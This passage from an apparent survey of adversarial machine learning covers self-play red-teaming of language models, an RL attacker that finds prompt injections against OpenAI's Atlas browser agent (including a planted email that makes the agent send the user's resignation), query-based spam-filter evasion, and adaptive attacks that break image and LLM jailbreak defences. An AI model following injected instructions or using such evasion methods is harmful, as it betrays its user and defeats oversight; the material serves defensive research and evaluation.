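AdvGame was much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks and about the same against GCG, which Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of their threat model. They ran all three attacks with default settings, so an attacker who tuned them to these defenders might do better. The figures are also hard to compare across papers. In Liu and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B, self-play cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%, a much larger proportional drop than the one in this table.

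The loss in usefulness differed between the two models. AdvGame left both within half a point of their original scores on general knowledge. Qwen still answered 94% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 100%, but Llama's rate fell from 99% to 70%, so part of Llama's safety came from refusing more requests.

Another experiment shows how much of AdvGame's improvement came from the game itself. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the Qwen training at a time and measured the percentage of prewritten attacks that succeeded:

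| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Training text comes from the latest models only | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In the full method, a running average of recent versions of each model writes the training text, which makes training more stable. Improving the attacker during training helped, especially on WildJailbreak, but the judge and the running average mattered more. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam is therefore weak evidence that a general-sum game is better than a zero-sum one.

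### Taking turns, and who leads in training

Other methods, such as *CHASE* (2026) and *MAGIC* (2026), update the two models in turn. In *CHASE*, neither model has access to the other's parameters. *MAGIC* describes its updates as an approximate solution to a bilevel problem in which the attacker leads. The defender learns the best response to each prompt, and the attacker learns to anticipate that response. Such explicit leader-follower models also exist for other parts of language-model training. In the examples in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the players are often a language model and the model that scores its outputs, and neither is an attacker.

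Treating the attacker as the leader fits a conversation, where the prompt comes before the reply, but not deployment, where the developer fixes the model and attackers then search for prompts that defeat it. The order of moves would not matter if the defender could choose the reply to each prompt separately, because the best reply to one prompt would not depend on which others the attacker sent. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every reply, so training it on new attacks can make it worse against old ones.

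*DACE* (2026), which builds on *MAGIC*, calls this adversarial forgetting and measures it as the average rise in the success rate of earlier attacks. If a set of attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the defender first trained on them and 20% of the time several rounds later, the rise is 15 percentage points. The paper also describes a problem with the attacker, which settles on a few successful strategies and stops exploring. To address both problems, *DACE* rewards the attacker for using different strategies and keeps old attacks in the defender's training data.

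The result on update speed suggests another way to make training resemble deployment. If the real attacker will move after the defender, the training attacker should adapt much faster than the defender, so that each version of the defender faces something close to a best response. Image training does this by running a new multi-step attack before every parameter update. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker gets only two updates for each defender update. Even that takes a lot of computation, because for each update the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and another model judges the replies. The attacker also has to be good enough to learn from the contest. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains it in advance to keep the defender from dominating.

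### Finding attacks and retraining

Developers use a similar loop on deployed models. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), industry and research teams commonly run an automated attacker against a model and then train the model on the attacks that worked. The paper is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read while working for someone else.

OpenAI describes such a loop in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker that finds prompt injections that work on this agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection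 several times before finalizing it.

OpenAI gives two reasons for using reinforcement learning, and they also explain why gradient attacks don't fit this problem. The harm may take many steps, such as finding a document and then emailing it, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it succeeded. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

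OpenAI says that when its attacker finds a new kind of injection, it trains an updated agent on the attacks that currently work. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The company also says that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and that it had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users by December 2025. Its post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

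Each release is still a commitment until the next one, but repeated rounds can help the developer. Finding attacks before release makes outsiders search longer, and retraining quickly shortens the time a discovered attack works. Suppose outsiders need 10 days to find an attack on each new version, and the developer needs 3 days to release a fix after someone first uses the attack. If the search starts again after every fix, a working attack exists for 3 of every 13 days, or 23% of the time. Doubling the search time to 20 days or halving the repair time to 1.5 days would each reduce this to 13%. The calculation assumes the developer notices an attack the first time someone uses it. An attacker who uses one rarely, against a few chosen victims, could keep it working for much longer.

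## What the attacker knows about the defence

In a Stackelberg game, the attacker is the follower and has a full view of the defence. An attacker on a deployed model usually starts out knowing less, and learning the rest takes time and may get him noticed. The defender has to decide whether to prepare for an attacker who knows everything or one who knows less.

### Degrees of knowledge

| What the attacker has | What he can do with it |
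|---|---|
| The parameters | Calculate gradients and search for his best response directly |
| The architecture and training data | Train a similar model and attack that |
| Scores in reply to queries | Measure how much each change moves the score |
| Yes-or-no answers to queries | Search for the point where the answer flips |
| Nothing | Try what has worked on other systems |

An attacker can move up this table by querying the model. If he can see a linear filter's scores, he can work out its weights by querying a blank input and then one input for each feature. With weights (2, 1) and a constant of −4, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) score −4, −2 and −3, and subtracting the first score from the other two gives the weights. A filter with n features takes n + 1 queries, after which he knows as much as a white-box attacker. A neural network takes many more, because the effect of a change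 depends on the rest of the input, but he can estimate the gradient at any one input in the same way.

The attacker can also work with guesses about the defender's model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes a gray-box attacker who lists several models the defender might be using, gives each a probability, and attacks their weighted average. Each output he sees from the real model lets him revise the probabilities. Suppose he thinks two spam filters are equally likely, and the first would block a test message with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. If the real filter blocks the message, the probability that it is the first one rises from 50% to 75%.

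### Probing a filter that only says yes or no

Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 how many queries an attacker needs if he learns only whether each message got through a spam filter. He knows which features the filter uses, and he starts with one message that it blocks and one that it delivers. He wants to find the smallest change to his spam that gets it delivered, which doesn't require knowing the whole filter.

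By querying a linear filter with continuous features, an attacker can provably get as close as he likes to the lowest possible cost of evasion. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Suppose the filter blocks a message when 2x₁ + x₂ is above 4. The attacker's spam is at (3, 1), and he knows that (1, 1) gets through. By repeatedly halving the gap between them, he finds that the filter's decision changes at x₁ = 1.5. He then lowers x₁ by 1, to 0.5, and finds he must raise x₂ by 2 before the filter blocks the message again, so the second feature has half the weight of the first. If both features cost the same to change, his lowest-cost disguise is to lower x₁ from 3 to 1.5 and leave x₂ alone.

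This doesn't work when each feature is the presence or absence of a word. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is then NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the delivered message, undoes every unnecessary change, then tries to replace two changes with one until no replacement works. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to have more effect than two of his, and he would have found that replacement.

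They tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. The typical disguise took 10 to 34 word changes. In every combination, the median disguise used at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and the worst used 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and one run took almost 6.5 million. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other, because swapping words between the two starting messages did not reveal a single useful word.

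A spammer could send 9,000 test messages to his own account, though the provider might notice, or retrain the filter before he finished. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against later versions. But they had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of filters to need far fewer queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to all classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region. There too, the attacker gets close to the lowest cost with polynomially many queries and without learning the whole boundary.

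### Attacking a copy

An attacker may not need to query the target. He can train a substitute model, use his full access to it to develop attacks, and then try the same altered inputs on the target. These attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

Mądry and colleagues measured this in 2017 on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent when the attacker calculated the changes on the network itself, on a second copy trained independently in the same way, or on a copy trained only on unaltered images. The CW attack maximises a wrong class's lead over the correct one.

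| Attack | The network itself | PGD-trained copy | Ordinary copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 | 64.2 | 86.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 | not tested | not tested |
| CW, 30 steps | 46.8 | 78.7 | not tested |

The strongest attack with full knowledge of the model left 46% accuracy and the strongest transferred attack left 64%, but the first used 20 steps and the second only 7. When both used 7 steps, the gap narrowed to 14 points. The attack with full knowledge lowered accuracy by 37 points, and the one transferred from a copy of the model lowered it by 23, about 62% as much.

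Knowing how the defender trained the network mattered more. Attacks calculated on the ordinary copy lowered the target's accuracy by less than 2 points, even though that copy had the same architecture. The 64% is an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker without the parameters, because this attacker used a single copy and sent no queries. The attacker could have trained several copies or used the target's outputs to improve the attacks.

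### The case for assuming that he knows everything

Kerckhoffs's principle, stated by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Applied to classifiers, it means that the defender should assume the attacker has the model. Departing employees or copied files can expose a model, and a defence that depends on secrecy may then fail everywhere at once. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) quote an earlier warning by Hardt and colleagues that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system, where volunteers donated their data to help reverse-engineer the secret formula.

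The principle also applies to classifiers, but they have no equivalent of a cipher's key. A cipher's designers can make a short key the only secret. Users can replace it in seconds, and the encrypted messages don't reveal it. A classifier's parameters take a long time to replace, and every answer reveals something about them, so there is even less reason to rely on keeping them secret.

In a zero-sum game, a defence prepared for an attacker with full knowledge is also safe against one who knows less, because the less informed attacker chooses from the same permitted changes and can't do more damage than the worst of them. Preparing for a less informed attacker doesn't give the same protection against one with full knowledge. Mądry and colleagues point out that networks trained on attacks generated on similar networks resist such attacks, but an attacker with full access who uses projected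 gradient descent (PGD) reliably defeats them.

Preparing for a better-informed attacker is no longer safe when the players have different goals. In the two-by-two spam game, committing to the strict filter earns the defender 3, because the spammer sees it and switches to mild spam. If the spammer can't see the filter and expects the lax one, he sends aggressive spam, and the defender gets 1 instead of the 2 that the lax filter would have earned.

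Brückner and colleagues objected that assuming full knowledge is usually too pessimistic, because mail providers and card companies don't publish their defences. But attackers can still learn about unpublished defences. Brückner and colleagues themselves write that spammers design their message templates to get low scores from popular filters, which requires some way of testing the templates against those filters.

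Their own alternative, in which both players choose at once, also gives the attacker a lot of information. He knows the defender's costs, which depend on the training sample. If the game has only one equilibrium, he could therefore calculate the filter without seeing it.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if each answers a different question. When deciding whether a defence is sound, it is better to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of it, because a leak does no harm if the defence has already passed that test. The defender can reasonably consider what most attackers will know when choosing between two sound defences.

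### Putting probabilities on the attacker

Some models fall between these positions, with the defender unsure about the attacker and using probabilities to represent that doubt. In a Bayesian game, a player has one of several types, each with its own goals, and the other player knows only how likely each type is. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies this to models that predict a number and gives conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) states that such games have had limited use because they are hard to compute.

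Roussillon and Loiseau made the problem easier for spam and fraud by letting the defender choose, for each possible input, the probability of flagging it. Suppose that a thief gains v dollars from an undetected purchase of that size and loses $100 if the bank stops it. If the bank flags such purchases with probability π, his average gain is

v(1 − π) − 100π = v − π(v + 100)

To limit a thief's expected gain to $50, the bank must flag a purchase of v dollars with probability π = (v − 50)/(v + 100). It would flag 25% of purchases of $100, 75% of purchases of $500, and none below $50. A thief then expects the same gain from any purchase above $50, so he has no reason to adjust the amount. With several types of thief, the bank chooses a limit for each type and flags each purchase with the highest probability that any of those limits requires. A lower limit causes more false alarms, so it is more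 worthwhile against types the bank thinks are common.

In this game, the defender does equally well whether or not the attacker sees the flagging probabilities. The attacker gains what the defender loses, except for the cost of false alarms, which the attacker can't influence. The equilibrium strategy is therefore also the min-max strategy, and Roussillon and Loiseau note that a Stackelberg leader's strategy would have the same property. They assume that both players know everything about the game except the attacker's type, though their training method doesn't require the defender to know all of this.

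Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of shared knowledge. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes it as advice for one side, who assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, abilities, beliefs and way of reasoning. The defender then chooses the action with the best average result under those probabilities. The defender doesn't need to find an equilibrium, because he doesn't assume that the opponent sees the game the same way.

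Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, used the method to revise the 2004 spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. The revised filter still considers every possible original of a message x′, and blocks x′ when

Σ P(spammer changes x into x′) · P(x | spam) > t

where the sum runs over the possible originals x, and t depends on how common x′ is in legitimate mail and on the penalties for errors. In the 2004 game the first probability is always 0 or 1, because the defender knows exactly what the spammer will do. Here the defender estimates it by simulation. The program draws, say, 1,000 possible spammers, each with his own gains, costs and belief about what the filter will block, and works out the best change for each. If 700 of them would turn x into x′, the probability is 0.7.

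The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress at the first level and centre the spammer's belief on the filter's assessment, with some spread.

They tested the filter on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add at most one word to each message. It classified more than 90% of the altered mail correctly, which was better than an ordinary filter managed even on unaltered mail. Part of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The simulated spammers nearly always add a word, so the filter treats an undisguised message as probably legitimate. A spammer who stopped disguising his mail could exploit this, as he could with the 2004 filter, although the new filter gives such mail a small probability of being spam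 instead of zero.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) applies a similar approach to a wider class of models and treats the attacker's changes as random. Adversarial training, the usual worst-case method, is a limiting case of this framework, so it corresponds to one extreme belief about the attacker.

### When hiding the model hurts the defender

Ghalme and colleagues studied a bank that trains its model to withstand applicants who know how it works, but then keeps the model secret. They found that the secrecy can make the bank's decisions much worse.

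Suppose applicants' scores follow a standard normal distribution, and those who score 0 or above will repay. Each applicant will raise their score by up to 2 points if that gets them a loan. A bank that publishes its rule sets the threshold at 2. Applicants between 0 and 2 raise their scores to exactly 2, and those below 0 don't move because they would need more than 2 points, so the bank makes no errors.

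Now the bank hides the threshold, and applicants estimate it at 1.9 from the results of people they know. Only 0.6% of the original scores fall between the estimated and true thresholds. But applicants between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 leave theirs unchanged. The bank refuses both groups, which make up 48% of all applicants, and every one would have repaid. If applicants had guessed 2.1 instead, only those between 0 and 0.1 would have given up, about 4% of the total. The loss comes from applicants raising their scores only to the estimated threshold, so a small error in the estimate affects everyone who moved. Applicants who added a small safety margin would avoid most of the loss.

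Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate with the model hidden minus the error rate with it published. They call the applicants whose result depends on this choice the enlargement set, and prove that the price is positive whenever

share of applicants in the enlargement set > 2 × error rate of the published model

Some people in the enlargement set get the right decision only if the bank publishes the model, and the rest only if it hides the model. The price of opacity is the first group's share of applicants minus the second's. The published model misclassifies everyone in the second group, so that group's share can't exceed the model's error rate. If the whole set's share is more than twice that rate, the first group must be larger. A published model with a 5% error rate would therefore make fewer errors than the same model hidden if hiding it changed the result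 for more than 10% of applicants. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Ghalme and colleagues also give an example in which the price is negative.

They then used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, with the site's own credit grades as the correct answers. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as available credit, and either knew the model or inferred its rule from a sample of other people's results. When applicants knew the model, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on honest data (84%). When the model was hidden, accuracy was about 9 points lower if each applicant saw only a few results, and still about 4 points lower if each saw 4,096. With small samples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied an approval that the published model would have given them. Applicants who knew few other borrowers were worst off.

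The result is a poor guide to spam or fraud because the followers in this study are applicants, many of whom the bank wants to approve. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the bank approves everyone in the enlargement set when its model is published and refuses them all when the model is hidden. If all the followers are attackers, those refusals are all correct, so hiding the model can only reduce errors. A mail provider falls between the bank and the all-attacker case, because newsletter publishers also adjust their messages to a filter they can't see.

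Secrecy hurts the bank because the bank no longer knows how applicants will react. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the bank could predict applicants' mistaken beliefs about its model, it could train the model for those beliefs instead.

### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

A defender also commits to a model based on assumptions about the attacker, which may be wrong even if the model never leaks. In the linear spam game with weights (2, 1), a defender who assumes that the sender's penalty for rewriting, ρ, is 10 expects every score to fall by 0.5, so a spam message at 0.8 should end at 0.3 and stay blocked. If ρ is actually 5, the score falls by 1 and the message gets through at −0.2. If ρ is higher than he assumes, he blocks mail more readily than he needs to, including mail from honest senders.

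Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy held up within that limit and dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded it. Training with a very large limit doesn't solve this, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart.

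Naveiro and colleagues tested how a mistaken belief about the attacker affects a spam filter. They compared their filter with the corresponding game-theoretic one, which assumes that the defender knows exactly how likely the spammer thinks he is to get caught. They then varied how far the spammer's real belief was from the assumed value. When the difference was small, both filters performed about equally well, as long as theirs allowed for only a little doubt about the spammer's belief. As the difference grew, the game-theoretic filter became less accurate, while theirs stayed above 89% accuracy at every setting. In a second test, which drew the spammer's beliefs from a different distribution than their filter assumed, it stayed above 87%.

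When the spammer behaved almost as expected, a filter that allowed for a wide range of spammer beliefs was less accurate than one that relied on its estimate of them. The simulated spammer in these tests differed from the defender's model only in his beliefs, and he still added at most one word. A real spammer might put his text in an image or use a word that isn't on the list. Assigning probabilities to his beliefs would not help then, because both filters consider only the changes that the defender thought of.

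## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

In the Stackelberg game, the defender's loss with a model θ is L(θ, a*(θ)), where a*(θ) is the attacker's best response to that model. A test that replays old attacks measures L(θ, a) for an attack a designed against other models. The result may look good because nobody has tried to defeat θ yet. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs or optimises against the particular defence, serves as a stand-in for a*(θ).

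### Why attacks give only an upper bound

An input counts towards robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly under every change in the permitted set S. A tester can only try some smaller set T of those changes, so

share of inputs correct under every change in T ≥ share correct under every change in S

A single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because an allowed change that nobody tried might still make the model fail. An input counts as a failure if any tested attack succeeds on it, so adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

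A tester who runs several attacks on a defence should count an input as broken if any of them breaks it, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on that input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend this scoring in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose a model classifies 100 test inputs correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 30 of them and attack B breaks 25, with 10 in common. Separately, the attacks leave accuracies of 70% and 75%, but together they break 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 55%. Reporting only the stronger attack's score of 70% would overstate robust accuracy by at least 15 points.

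The bound is exact only for the tested inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, measured robustness on 1,024 images. With a sample of that size and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone could put the measured accuracy about 3 points above or below the accuracy on all images of the same kind.

### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD can fail either because the model is robust or because the gradient guiding the attack is useless, and measured accuracy looks the same in both cases. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes the gradient useless.

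Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a value from 31 to 32 leaves the rounded value at 30, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a step. But raising the value from 31 to 36 changes the rounded value to 40, and the classifier that receives the rounded image is as easy to fool as before. Because the rounded image is close to the original, an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step did not exist, and this approximation is usually good enough for the attack to work.

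Rounding produces what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong. Random steps produce stochastic gradients, which change from one run to the next, so an attacker has to average over many runs. Defences that feed an image through a network many times can make the gradient vanish or explode.

They examined nine methods from the 2018 ICLR conference whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for some of them:

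| What the defence does | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes each colour value as a series of steps | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | 33 | 0 |
| Moves the image towards ones that a generative model finds likely | 46 | 9 |

The paper that introduced random resizing had tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns. It dismissed an attack on the full range as "computationally impossible", although an attacker only needs to sample from that range. The paper on the generative defence also ruled out an attack on the whole system, because the gradients vanished and the attack would need a lot of computation.

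The 30% in the second row is lower than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding in the same study. The training attacker had been too weak to find the worst changes to encoded images, so the model never learned to resist them. The two methods that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what had been claimed.

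They list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs;
- random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed;
- raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

The encoding defence showed the second sign in its original paper. Its reported accuracy was 80% against the paper's white-box attack but only 67% against changes copied from another model, even though a white-box attacker could have used those same changes.

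These signs can reveal a bad test, but their absence does not prove that a test is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat checking for the five signs as sufficient, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of them.

### Thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to adapt

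Adaptive testing then became normal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested adaptively, and circumvented every one. They had chosen the thirteen to cover different ideas and reported every result, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the findings.

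The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the defences on CIFAR-10 under attack. The limit ε was 8 or very close to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was about 2.5.

| Defence | Claimed | Re-tested | What the original test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | It used too few steps and no attack that queried the model directly |
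| Combines yes-or-no classifiers through an error-correcting code | 57 | under 5 | A redundant calculation made the gradients unstable |
| Trains several networks to disagree about wrong classes | 48.4 | 0 | The attacks stopped before they had converged |
| Averages the outputs for blends of the image with other images | about 57 | 43.9 | It averaged failed attacks instead of attacking the averaged output |
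| Scores each class with its own adversarially trained detector | 55 | 37 | The attack could raise a wrong class's score without changing the answer |

The diverse ensemble shows how much a defence's measured accuracy can depend on attack settings unrelated to the idea behind the defence. The original tests ran PGD for ten steps. Making each step three times as large cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack on the images still classified correctly reduced it to zero.

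The error-correcting defence was still nearly 40% accurate when the attacker could change every colour value by half of the full range. Changes that large can make every picture the same grey, so accuracy should have fallen to the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. The attack was clearly failing, but the defence's inventors cited the decline in accuracy as evidence that their gradients were sound.

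The blending defence added only about one point to the 42.5% that the underlying network scored without it. Some other defences made adversarial training less effective. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%.

Some of the thirteen defences tried to detect altered images and reject them. One reportedly caught 71% of attacks. It checked whether an image was unusually sensitive to noise or produced an unusually confident answer, because the images that standard attacks produce do one or the other. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images that resembled ordinary ones in both respects, and the detector caught none of them.

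Breaking these defences took no new techniques, and the attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the papers that proposed the defences. An elaborate attack has more parts that can fail without the tester noticing. The inventors also had less reason to keep looking after their own attack failed, because they hoped to publish that result.

### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Many of these mistakes were in the settings, so a program with no settings to choose should prevent them. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack,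 uses no gradients and runs a random search guided by the model's scores.

The two versions of PGD maximise different losses because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident model. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that a computer stores the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as zero. The second version therefore uses a ratio. For a correctly classified image, its basic form is

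−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This is −1/4 for the scores above, both before and after the multiplication. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack based on score ratios.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, nearly all from recent papers on robustness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported in every case but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47% to 44%.

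Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. No fixed test can be the strongest for every model, because developers can always tailor a defence to it. For example, a spam filter that blocked only the messages in a test collection would pass the test but stop no other spam. Developers can also tailor a defence unintentionally, by adjusting it until AutoAttack stops working.

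AutoAttack also missed some weaknesses that Tramèr and colleagues found by hand. Its evaluation included four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. On the defence that keeps the strongest signals, it left 18.5% accuracy while their attack left 0.16%, though the two teams may have tested different trained copies. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious inputs, because it looks for a wrong class without trying to avoid rejection.

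Software can do part of the adapting. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, it found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them and did about as well or better on the rest. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool will ever be enough. The results are compatible with that view, because the program can only combine parts that people have already thought of.

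### The same pattern in language models

Defences for language models have a similar record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, defeated all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers had mostly tested such defences against fixed sets of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than the practice for image classifiers a decade earlier.

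Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) found in *Adaptive Adversaries* that attacks on AI agents succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt, but in 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker could make up to 15 attempts and adapt each one to the earlier replies. A test limited to one attempt would have missed most of these successful attacks.

Some of the increase may come from repetition alone. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Comparing 15 adapted attempts with 15 that ignore the replies would separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition. The total increase matters more to a defender, because a real attacker can both adapt and repeat.

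Averages across scenarios can also mislead, because an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose the one where the model is weakest. One of the models in that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, gave way in 8.3% of cases overall but in 60% of cases in one of the 21 scenarios. The 60% figure is based on few trials, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even 36% is far above the average.

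### What a sound test states

A claim of robustness has to be specific enough for someone else to disprove. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each colour value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but think the threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can query the model. This is a weaker form of Kerckhoffs's principle, which would also give the attacker the parameters.

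The attack must target the whole defence. Many of the original tests of test-time defences attacked only the underlying model. Suppose a system combines a classifier with a detector. Out of 100 images altered to fool the classifier, 90 succeed, and the detector catches 80 of those, so 10 get through. An attacker who knows about the detector would search for images that fool both, and many more than 10 might exist. The test should count an input as broken if any permitted alteration of it gets past the complete system. It should also report how many unaltered inputs the detector rejects, since a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly against attacks.

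Some components of a defence may need their own attack, while others may not. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined used three networks, random sampling and a four-term score. They found that only one term made much difference, and an attack on that term alone cut accuracy to under 5%. Removing components one at a time shows which ones contribute to robustness.

The attacker's budget includes the number of steps, starting points and tries at each input. The natural rule for steps and starting points is to double them until accuracy stops falling. The tester then publishes the whole curve. For a random defence, the number of tries can matter more. One version of the four-term defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could win by submitting the same image repeatedly.

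Checking the attack is as important as running it. Besides looking for the five signs, a tester can run the same code on an undefended model, where it should succeed almost every time. One of the thirteen defences came with its own version of PGD, which did not take the gradient's sign. This made the attack much weaker on confident models, and the same faulty code was part of the defence. Tests on language models can go wrong in another way, because testers often use a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that these judges can be fooled too, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

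Defenders who change a defence after testing it have to test it again, because the earlier attacker adapted to the old version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to held-out data, which stops being a fair test once developers have tuned a model to it. Publishing the code and the trained model lets outsiders carry out that final test, which matters because the inventors know the defence best but have the least incentive to break it.

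### Proving a lower bound

Attacks can only push the estimate of robust accuracy down from above. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change in the permitted set alters the model's answer for a given input. The share of inputs that have a certificate and a correct answer is the certified accuracy, and

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the tested attacks

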